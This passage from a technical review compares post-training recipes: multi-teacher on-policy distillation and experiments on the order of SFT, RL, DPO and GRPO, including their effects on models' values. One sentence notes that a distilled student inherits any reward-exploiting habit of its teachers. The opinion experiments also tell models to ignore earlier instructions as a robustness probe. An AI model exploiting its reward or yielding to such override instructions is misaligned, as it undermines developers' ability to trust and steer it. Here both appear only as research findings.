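| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every benchmark with a tenth of the compute. It also raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 from 90.0 to 93.3, a gain of only one problem out of 30, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

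The saving from distillation depends on having a stronger teacher, which needs its own reinforcement learning. Qwen was training larger models anyway, and these could serve as teachers. A developer's largest model has no larger in-house model to learn from, but it can learn from specialists of its own size, since each teacher has to be better in only one area.

### MiMo-V2-Flash: one teacher for each area

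Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the new post-training sequence for a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as search, coding, tool use, mathematics and safety. In the last stage, a single student model answered prompts from all areas, and the specialist in each prompt's area served as its teacher.

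Xiaomi's team wanted to avoid what it calls the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. It also argues that earlier ways of combining specialists, such as averaging their weights or training on a fixed set of their answers, lose much of what the specialists learned.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
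| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA | 84.9 | 84.9 (the student itself) | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student scored higher than its best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks that Xiaomi reports. It fell short on others, closing 88% of the gap to its best teacher on SWE-bench Verified but only 32% on BrowseComp. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains is therefore too strong.

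In some areas the best teacher was the student's own starting checkpoint. Distilling from that checkpoint acts as a penalty on drift. It has no effect at first, because the two models are identical, but it pulls the student back as training in other areas changes it. Creative writing still lost 3.9 points.

By default, the MiMo team adds an ordinary reward to the teacher's signal, so the weight of each token is

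$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \alpha\, A_{\mathrm{reward}}$$

The reward term lets a student outperform its teacher, because a correct answer earns credit even where the teacher would have written something else. The team also plotted results on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench for three runs, which used the reward alone, the teacher alone, and both, and presents the curves as evidence that distillation works better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The curves cover only one mathematics and one coding benchmark, so they can't show whether distillation prevents the see-saw effect across many areas.

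### DeepSeek-V4 drops the mixed stage

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps most of the V3.2 pipeline but replaces its entire mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. Each specialist went through SFT and then GRPO in its own area. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties and context limits, so distillation can transfer a way of answering as well as skill in a subject.

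The training objective is a weighted sum of the student's divergences from all the teachers, and on a given task the student learns from the relevant teacher. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the full vocabulary because it found that using only the sampled tokens often makes training unstable.

DeepSeek says it made the change because averaging weights or mixing rewards often lowers performance, a problem that distillation largely avoids. But it had earlier reported that V3.2's mixed stage closed the remaining gap between the model and its specialists. In describing the new stage, DeepSeek doesn't compare the two methods on the same specialists, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

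### Solar Open 2 and the reward inside a teacher

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company Upstage used twelve teachers for its 250-billion-parameter model. After SFT and a round of reinforcement learning on mostly scientific and mathematical tasks, Upstage trained specialists in reasoning, agent work, and preference and alignment. The last group includes instruction-following, human preference, safety and declining to answer when unsure. Upstage ran preference training in parallel with reasoning training, whereas other recipes place it before or after.

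Upstage chose distillation over SFT on the specialists' answers because a model that has to work in every area at once encounters many situations created by its own errors. Unlike Xiaomi, it adds no reward. A teacher can score a single answer to a prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group of answers, so distillation covers many more prompts with the same number of samples. Upstage also argues that the reward is already implicit in a specialist trained with reinforcement learning.

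In the ideal case this is exact. If the specialist is the perfect solution $\pi^*$ of the penalized objective, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*) = \log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\, r(x,y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

The term in large brackets is the specialist's training objective. Moving the student closer to the specialist therefore raises that objective, with feedback at every token instead of at the end of the response. Real specialists only approximate the solution, and the formula does not apply to those trained without a drift penalty. The student also inherits any habit a specialist used to exploit its reward, although Upstage is right that this stage adds no new way to exploit it.

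Without a reward, the student has less chance to outdo its teachers. Upstage accepts this because its goal is to match twelve strong specialists.

Solar Open 2's team describes the full-vocabulary comparison as a departure from earlier recipes, including DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek-V4 also uses it. Both recipes avoid storing the probabilities. For Solar Open 2, the teacher sends 4,096 internal values per position, and the training code uses them to rebuild the probabilities of all 196,608 tokens.

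### When teachers disagree

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a recipe with several teachers must specify which one applies to a prompt and how to handle conflicts between them. Solar Open 2 sends each prompt to exactly one teacher. The company Reflection used a looser rule for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model with an agentic teacher and an alignment teacher. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection always sent mathematics and coding prompts to the agentic teacher and safety prompts to the alignment teacher. For instruction-following and long documents, each answer was equally likely to go to either teacher.

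Reflection had first tried to merge the two teachers with SFT, using both teachers' training data plus answers sampled from them. SFT alone did not match both teachers' performance, but starting distillation from that checkpoint closed most of the gap. The merged model scored 67.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 62.2 for the agentic teacher, and 79.3 on IFBench, against 77.3 for the alignment teacher. On DeepSWE, another software engineering test, it scored 40.2, below the agentic teacher's 43.4. Reflection added no reward during distillation, so a reward can't explain the gains over the teachers. They may come from what the other teacher taught, or partly from chance.

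Reflection also looked for a failure it calls "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on what a prompt looks like. To test for this, it placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, until stronger cues made the conversational setting obvious.

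### GLM-5 learns from its own past

GLM-5's post-training ends with a distillation stage to restore earlier skills that subsequent training had eroded. *GLM-5* reports that Z.ai used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers instead of training separate specialists. Each teacher's prompts came from its own training set.

The teacher's log ratio replaces the advantage in the GRPO formula. The team sampled 32 answers to each question in the reasoning stage but needed only one for distillation, where it used batches of 1,024.

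This repair takes far less compute than training a set of specialists, since the teachers already exist. But it can only restore abilities the model once had, and a specialist trained separately from other tasks might have reached a higher level.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 tested a similar repair in mathematics. Distillation scored only one point higher than GRPO on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so the result is weak evidence that distillation restores more.

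### Distillation before reinforcement learning

Distillation tends to come late because the specialists have to finish their own reinforcement learning before a developer can distill them into one model. A developer that already has a larger finished model can distill from it earlier.

| Recipe | Teachers | Place of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists and the student's own starting checkpoint | Last |
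| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Last |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | Last |
| Beam | Two specialists | Last |
| GLM-5 | Its own earlier checkpoints | Last |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Its own earlier checkpoints | Between reinforcement learning stages |
| Muse Glimmer | A larger model | Between SFT and reinforcement learning |

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for consumer hardware, in October 2026. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes SFT, then on-policy distillation from Meta's much larger Muse Spark, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and human preference. Meta's team found that reinforcement learning consistently produced better results after distillation than directly after SFT, but they give no figures for this.

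*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* examines a smaller case. The student, the base model Qwen3-4B, averaged 18.9% across six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, while the Qwen3-14B teacher averaged 42.1%. The researchers trained the student with either SFT on the teacher's correct answers or distillation on the student's own answers, then ran the same RLVR from several checkpoints from each method.

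The distilled and SFT models started RLVR at similar accuracy, with the SFT models slightly ahead. After 260 steps, the distilled models reached 38.5–43.1% and the SFT models 33.4–36.8%. The SFT models had stalled by about step 100, while the distilled ones were still improving. Differences in entropy did not explain the gap, since their entropy ranges overlapped.

The advantage also appeared with two smaller students, but in those cases the distilled models also started RLVR with higher accuracy. Distillation used more compute than SFT because it sampled four answers to each prompt, while SFT used one stored solution. The researchers also cite a study of vision-language models in which distillation left more entropy than SFT before reinforcement learning, but the final result was no better.

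### Preparing the student and the teacher

The same researchers also tried the reverse order and found that distilling last can lower accuracy. They trained the student with RLVR to 38.5% accuracy, close to the teacher's level, and then distilled it from that teacher. Its accuracy fell to 28.4%, even though its probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's.

A short SFT stage on the teacher's answers worked better as preparation. It raised the best score during distillation from 33.6% to 35.4% and largely prevented the later decline. Most of the benefit came within 75 to 150 steps, and longer SFT added nothing.

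Recipes such as GLM-5's also distill into a student that has already had extensive reinforcement learning, but their teachers come from the same training run or are better than the student in the area they teach. The student in this experiment had little left to learn from its teacher on the test problems.

A bigger teacher didn't produce a better student. With 200 steps of distillation, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 32.7% from an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 29.3% from a 32-billion-parameter one. Training the 14-billion-parameter teacher with RLVR before distillation improved both teacher and student. The teacher's accuracy rose from 42.1% to about 57%, and its students peaked at 38.5–43.7%, depending on the teacher checkpoint. SFT on the teacher's own correct answers improved neither.

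The two kinds of preparation partly add up, as the scores after 200 steps of distillation show:

| Preparation | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| SFT for the student | 35.3% |
| RLVR for the teacher | 42.2% |
| Both | 43.8% |

This result supports the central step of the 2026 recipes, improving the teachers with reinforcement learning before distilling them. It doesn't show that training a teacher first is efficient. RLVR applied directly to the student had reached 38.5% without any teacher, and the best route also required reinforcement learning on a model more than three times as large. The experiment didn't involve several teachers with different skills, where the case for distillation should be strongest.

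Accuracy also fell with longer training, from an average of 33.1% at step 40 to 30.4% at step 200 across nine runs with teachers of three sizes. A developer who tracks only the divergence would miss this decline, because the divergence keeps falling.

### Distilling more than once

Nvidia distills specialists into Nemotron 3 Ultra twice. Xiaomi's team describes a cycle of repeated distillation in which the distilled student could go back into specialized reinforcement learning to produce stronger teachers for the next student. For MiMo-V2-Flash, the team left scaling up this cycle to future work.

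The benefit of repeating SFT and distillation probably depends on using a new teacher each round. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* reports a small test in which a 1.7-billion-parameter student went through four rounds of both. With the same final teacher in every round, the student's average on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 19.5% to 16.6%. With a more advanced checkpoint of the teacher each time, it finished at 21.4%. Each schedule was run only once, and many answers hit the length limit. On the full set of seven benchmarks, even the best schedule scored 0.9 points below a single distillation stage.

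## Experiments that change the order of stages

Developers of large models rarely train the same model twice to test the effect of swapping two stages. Researchers have run such tests on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with mathematics problems and survey questions. The evidence so far favours SFT before reinforcement learning, although several published comparisons used faulty SFT runs.

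### SFT and reinforcement learning in both orders

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B in both orders and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the average and the accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 14.1 | 64.8 |
| SFT | 47.3 | 21.2 | 83.0 |
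| RL | 49.4 | 21.2 | 83.6 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 24.5 | 86.4 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 | 10.5 | 73.6 |
| RL, then SFT with a drift penalty | 38.3 | 13.1 | 70.2 |

SFT after reinforcement learning removed 12 of the 15 points that reinforcement learning had added. The resulting model scored 10 points lower than the model trained only with SFT. The reinforced model must have learned less from the demonstrations than the base model did, because the two would have scored the same if SFT had simply overwritten the earlier stage.

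Fu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity, the capacity to keep learning. Reinforcement learning left the model with very low entropy. When SFT began, entropy rose sharply and accuracy dropped. Entropy then fell slowly and levelled off after about 90 steps. When SFT started from the base model, entropy rose briefly and then kept falling as accuracy improved.

The SFT settings may also have contributed to the poor result. A later reproduction found that Fu and colleagues' SFT baseline used a tenth of the learning rate in comparable work and was clearly undertrained. If the SFT stage after reinforcement learning used the same rate, the model may have lost its old way of solving problems before it had fully learned the new one.

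The source of the demonstrations also matters. They came from DeepSeek-R1, whose long solutions differ from what a reinforced 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writes. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Limite 1B all went through SFT after reinforcement learning without such a collapse, but their SFT data included answers from the reinforced model itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence against following reinforcement learning with SFT on another model's solutions alone, but it doesn't rule out SFT on data that includes the reinforced model's own answers.

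### What the non-decoupling theorem proves

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that the second stage always damages the results of the first, whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning comes first. They measure SFT by loss on the demonstrations and reinforcement learning by average reward. They assume that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution and that rewards are bounded.

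Their first result covers SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It assumes that SFT has worked perfectly, so that the model gives every answer exactly the probability it has in the data. Reinforcement learning then reaches the exact solution of the penalized objective, with the SFT model as its reference. Taking the negative logarithm of that solution and averaging over the demonstrations shows that the SFT loss changes by

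$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \mathrm{data}}\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the data. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so $C$ can't be negative.

Suppose that half the demonstrations for a prompt give a correct answer and half give a wrong one, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a β of 0.5. After perfect SFT, the SFT loss is 0.69. Reinforcement learning then raises the correct answer's probability from 50% to 88%, and the SFT loss rises to 1.13 because the model imitates the wrong demonstrations less often, which is what a developer would want.

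$C$ can also be zero. If every demonstration is correct and the reward depends only on correctness, the perfectly trained model already gets the full reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't change it. The loss rises only if some answers in the data get a higher reward than others.

The second result covers SFT after reinforcement learning and depends heavily on its assumptions. Niu and colleagues assume that SFT moves the model at least a minimum divergence $a$ from the reinforced checkpoint. In the proof, they also assume without justification that the reward falls by at least $\lambda$ times the divergence, where $\lambda$ is positive. It follows that SFT lowers the reward by at least $a\lambda$.

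They justify the second step by treating the reinforced checkpoint as a local maximum of the reward. But with a drift penalty, the checkpoint maximizes the reward minus the penalty, so the reward itself can still rise. In the example above, reinforcement learning stops at 88% correct answers. SFT on correct demonstrations alone would push the model towards 100% and increase the reward.

Niu and colleagues also tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B. They used a dataset of 10,657 sentences from the linguistics literature, each labelled as grammatical or not, and the task was to predict the label. SFT ran for two epochs, and GRPO gave a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. When GRPO followed SFT, the SFT loss on test examples jumped and eventually exceeded the base model's. When SFT followed GRPO, the reward dropped sharply and ended at 0.343 (about 67% accuracy), below the base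 model's 0.385 (about 69%).

Neither the theorem nor the experiment shows which order is better, because one order is measured by imitation loss and the other by reward. Comparing them would require the accuracy of both finished models, which Niu and colleagues don't report for SFT followed by GRPO. Two epochs of labelled examples also left the model worse at the task than the base model, which is odd and suggests a problem with the settings.

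### Training on both at once

Niu and colleagues recommend optimizing SFT and reinforcement learning jointly. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), similarly argues that separate stages let the bias from SFT grow too large. *UFT* (NeurIPS 2025) proposes a unified method because SFT can overfit, while reinforcement learning depends heavily on the strength of the base model.

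Researchers have combined the two in several ways:

- SRFT, the method of Fu and colleagues, adds the two losses in every batch and uses entropy to set their weights.
- LUFFY puts expert solutions among the model's own answers in GRPO.
- ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT on problems the model couldn't solve.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the opening of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.
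- HPT uses SFT on a problem when every attempt fails and GRPO otherwise.

In a preliminary test, Fu and colleagues found that adding the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning losses together trained the model more efficiently than running the two stages in turn. Their full method, SRFT, which also combines the two in a single stage, averaged 59.1 on their five benchmarks, compared with 52.5 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

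### Two bugs in the comparison

That advantage disappeared when *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) checked the SFT baselines. Several of the published comparisons had used SFT software with two bugs.

To save memory, training software splits a batch into small parts and adds up their gradients. Since September 2024, the widely used library DeepSpeed had been passing on only the first part's gradients when it kept the optimizer in CPU memory instead of on the GPU, so the rest of the batch had no effect.

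The second bug, in the training framework OpenRLHF, gave every part of a batch equal weight regardless of its length. If one part contains 100 answer tokens and another 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second.

Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix alone raised it to 53.4. The mixed methods ran on different software that didn't have the DeepSpeed bug, so the bug weakened only the baselines they were compared with. SRFT's baseline had a separate problem, its low learning rate. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it scored 48.3, and with the usual settings it scored 53.8.

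They then trained models with correct SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO, repeating the whole sequence three times. They used the same 46,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solutions as the mixed methods.

| Comparison | Base model | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL, then SFT | Best mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 52.5 | 37.4 | 59.1 (SRFT) |
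| Limozin and colleagues, six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.2 | 57.0 | not tested | 53.2 (SRFT) |
| Limozin and colleagues, five benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 43.7 | not tested | 21.5 (HPT) |

The two Qwen rows cover different benchmarks. On the five that Fu and colleagues used, the corrected sequence averages 62.5, which is 10 points above their own run of the same sequence and 3.4 above SRFT. Running the same order better therefore changed the average by about two thirds as much as swapping the stages had.

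The sequence includes a full SFT stage on top of its 500 reinforcement learning steps, so its advantage might have come from extra training. To check, Limozin and colleagues cut reinforcement learning to 50 steps with a higher learning rate. The Qwen model still averaged 55.6, using an estimated 45% less compute than LUFFY and 59% less than ReLIFT.

The margin was much larger for Llama, whose pretraining contained less mathematics. After SFT, Llama began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the possible reward, while the mixed methods LUFFY and ReLIFT never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. When a model solves almost no problems, the reinforcement part of a mixed method gets little reward to learn from.

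The learning rate may add to the problem. The SFT stage used a rate 50 times higher than the standard reinforcement learning stage did, so a single rate for a joint run would be too low for SFT or too high for reinforcement learning.

Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Some of the Llama scores come from runs with a different prompt template. SRFT also kept a lead of 62.5 to 59.9 on three tests outside mathematics. Nobody in this comparison applied a mixed method to a properly trained SFT model, so mixing might still help as a later stage.

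### Conflicting results outside mathematics

*The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* studied models that reason about images. SFT on long chains of thought improved the models' answers to difficult questions but made them wordy and lowered their scores on simple questions. Reinforcement learning encouraged shorter answers and better generalization. According to Niu and colleagues, the study compared running the stages in turn, interleaving them and moving gradually from one to the other, and found no synergy with any of these methods.

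This may be consistent with the mathematics results. Long reasoning helps on competition problems, so the drawbacks of wordiness show up only when a benchmark also includes easy questions.

The need for a supervised start seems clearer for agents. When *ACLArena* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to search tasks without SFT, the share of outputs in a valid format fell during training, and more answers reached the length limit. A search agent that can't write a valid query gets no search results, so it has little chance of earning a reward.

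### DPO and GRPO in both orders

Opinions make it easier to trace which stage a model follows, because researchers can train the model on different opinions at each stage. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu and colleagues did this with three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. The set included 200 questions that divide people by party, 156 by education and 104 by religion.

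Liu and colleagues varied the share of training examples that agreed with one group from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%. They then measured how often each model gave that group's majority answer, counting only answers that matched either group's majority. If 70% of the examples are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer 85% of the time, it has exaggerated the imbalance by 15 points.

The study ran two experiments on each of five training paths. The first used balanced data in every stage before the last and varied the data in the last stage. The second also varied the last stage's data, to try to bring the eleven Llama models with different party leanings back to the political center. All paths began with SFT because a model first had to learn to answer with an option's number.

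| Path | Exaggeration of an imbalance in the last stage | Removing an existing leaning in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Strong | A second SFT stage works for all eleven models |
| SFT, DPO | Strong | Extreme leanings require a clear majority of opposing examples |
| SFT, GRPO | Weak | Similar to DPO, but fails in the most extreme case |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | Strong | Less effective, and fails for some models |
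| SFT, DPO, GRPO | Weakest | Keeps the most of the original leaning, and fails for some models |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that the order of DPO and GRPO matters, but swapping the two also changed which method received the unbalanced data. Both paths that ended in DPO exaggerated strongly, and both that ended in GRPO did so weakly, regardless of the earlier stages. The experiment therefore mainly shows that DPO exaggerates more than GRPO. The earlier stages had a smaller effect, seen in the difference between GRPO directly after SFT and GRPO after a balanced DPO stage.

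They suggest that DPO makes the model confident, which leaves GRPO with few differences between answers to reward. If a model chooses one option with 99% probability, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain only that option, so the model learns nothing from them.

In the second experiment's three-stage paths, both early stages trained the model toward the original leaning, while in the two-stage paths only SFT did. That additional training may explain some of the longer paths' resistance to change.

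How much the last stage shapes a model's opinions therefore depends on the training method used in that stage. A final SFT stage largely determines them. After a final DPO stage, they reflect both the new data and the model's earlier leaning. When GRPO follows DPO, the earlier stages have the most influence.

Models that express the same opinions after training can still differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers. Liu and colleagues told the Llama models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had been neutral throughout complied on 58% of the questions. Those that had become neutral after starting out Republican complied on 7%, and those that had started out Democratic on 5%.

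Undoing part of the last stage's change to the weights gave the opposite pattern. Models that had the same leaning throughout hardly changed any answers, but those whose leaning had been reversed in that stage changed their answers on roughly half of the questions, so the last stage had not erased the earlier training.

These experiments use short multiple-choice answers, and the same kind of question appears in every stage. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their answers followed the proportions in the data much more closely. The differences between paths may therefore be smaller for reasoning models.

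### Values through SFT and preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions models expressed during a more ordinary training sequence, using free-form answers and public datasets. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on one of two SFT datasets, then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model. At regular points they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

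SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and 72.3% of its relevant examples are neutral. Training on it raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67% of the relevant examples are supportive, barely changed the neutral share and raised the supportive share by 15 points.

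Preference training on two standard datasets usually had a much smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, but in some of their results it was larger: SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, and PPO raised it by 20.

In standard preference pairs, the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in style or length, so the pairs contain little information about values. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO had no effect. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO's drift penalty kept the model close to its SFT checkpoint, and a weaker penalty allowed more change.

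SFT seems to set opinions strongly at whatever stage it comes. It always came first here, so its influence could be due to its position, but Liu and colleagues found that a second SFT stage reset the models' leanings even at the end of training. Preference training can also change opinions if the paired responses express different opinions on the issue.

### Does the bottleneck decide the order?

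Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, propose that developers choose each stage according to what is currently holding the model back. Their survey distinguishes three such bottlenecks:

- If the model almost never produces a useful kind of answer, it needs examples from outside, usually through SFT.
- If it can produce good answers but often makes mistakes along the way, it needs training on its own answers, usually through reinforcement learning.
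- If it has learned something in a form that is costly or easily lost, it needs a stage that preserves or transfers the skill, such as distillation.

The Llama and Qwen results fit this proposal, as do the experiments on opinions. SFT before reinforcement learning had a much larger advantage over mixed methods for Llama, which could solve fewer problems at the start than Qwen. In the opinion experiments, GRPO could not bring the most extreme models back to the middle, presumably because they almost never sampled the opposing answer. SFT supplied that answer directly and worked every time.

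HPT is a harder test because it applies a similar rule to individual problems, using SFT when the model fails every attempt and GRPO when at least one succeeds. It still averaged lower than the fixed sequence, with 52.7 against 57.0 on Qwen and 21.5 against 43.7 on Llama.

HPT's Llama score is also 12.4 points below that of SFT alone. HPT chooses SFT whenever the model fails, so with such a weak starting model it should have spent most of its time on SFT. HPT may have been right that the model needed SFT, but its supervised updates were probably too few or too small. The result shows that a developer has to know both what the bottleneck is and how much training will remove it.

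The proposal is also hard to refute as it stands, because it can explain either result. If SFT after reinforcement learning helps, as in Limite 1B, the explanation is that the model lacked some skill. If it hurts, as in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the explanation is that supervised updates overwrote what the model learned through reinforcement learning, which is one of the failures the survey lists. To predict the result, the proposal needs a measurement that developers can take before choosing the next stage.

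*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* found that neither accuracy nor entropy predicted the advantage of distilled models over SFT models in RLVR. It suggests another measure for distillation, based on answers sampled from the student before training. The measure is the share of tokens in those answers to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. The teacher with the highest share was the best choice for two of three students, while the teacher with the lowest divergence gave the worst result for the two smaller students. This is promising, but it is based on three students from one model family.

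*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews experiments that applied reinforcement learning to a model at different points in pretraining. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the answers the model already favoured more likely. Without SFT, it could improve both single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved within many attempts. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them might therefore choose a different order from one who needs a good first answer.

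### From small models to large recipes

The mechanisms behind these results should apply to models of any size, but the strength of each effect is much less certain.

One reason is that the demonstrations in the mathematics experiments, used to train a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, came from DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger and had been through extensive reinforcement learning. Part of the benefit of "SFT first" therefore came from DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. A laboratory training its strongest model has no better model of its own to copy, so its first SFT stage may contribute less.

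The reinforcement stages were also short. Limozin and colleagues ran 500 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. A longer run could make up for a poor start or gradually erase the benefits of a good one, and a short experiment would not show either effect.

Large recipes also cover different skills in different stages, as DeepSeek did when it added writing in R1's second SFT stage. Most of the small experiments use one kind of task throughout, so they can show how a later stage damages an earlier skill but not what the model gains from the new material.

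*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides some evidence on values from much larger models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only Gemini's SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, the resulting models behaved very much like the released ones, which had also gone through all of the later training. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT does most to set a model's values.

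Google DeepMind cautions that the result may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. Tulu 3's safety scores fell after SFT, which gives some support to this caution. Similar scores before and after Gemini's later stages could mean that those stages barely affect safety or that Google designed them to protect it.
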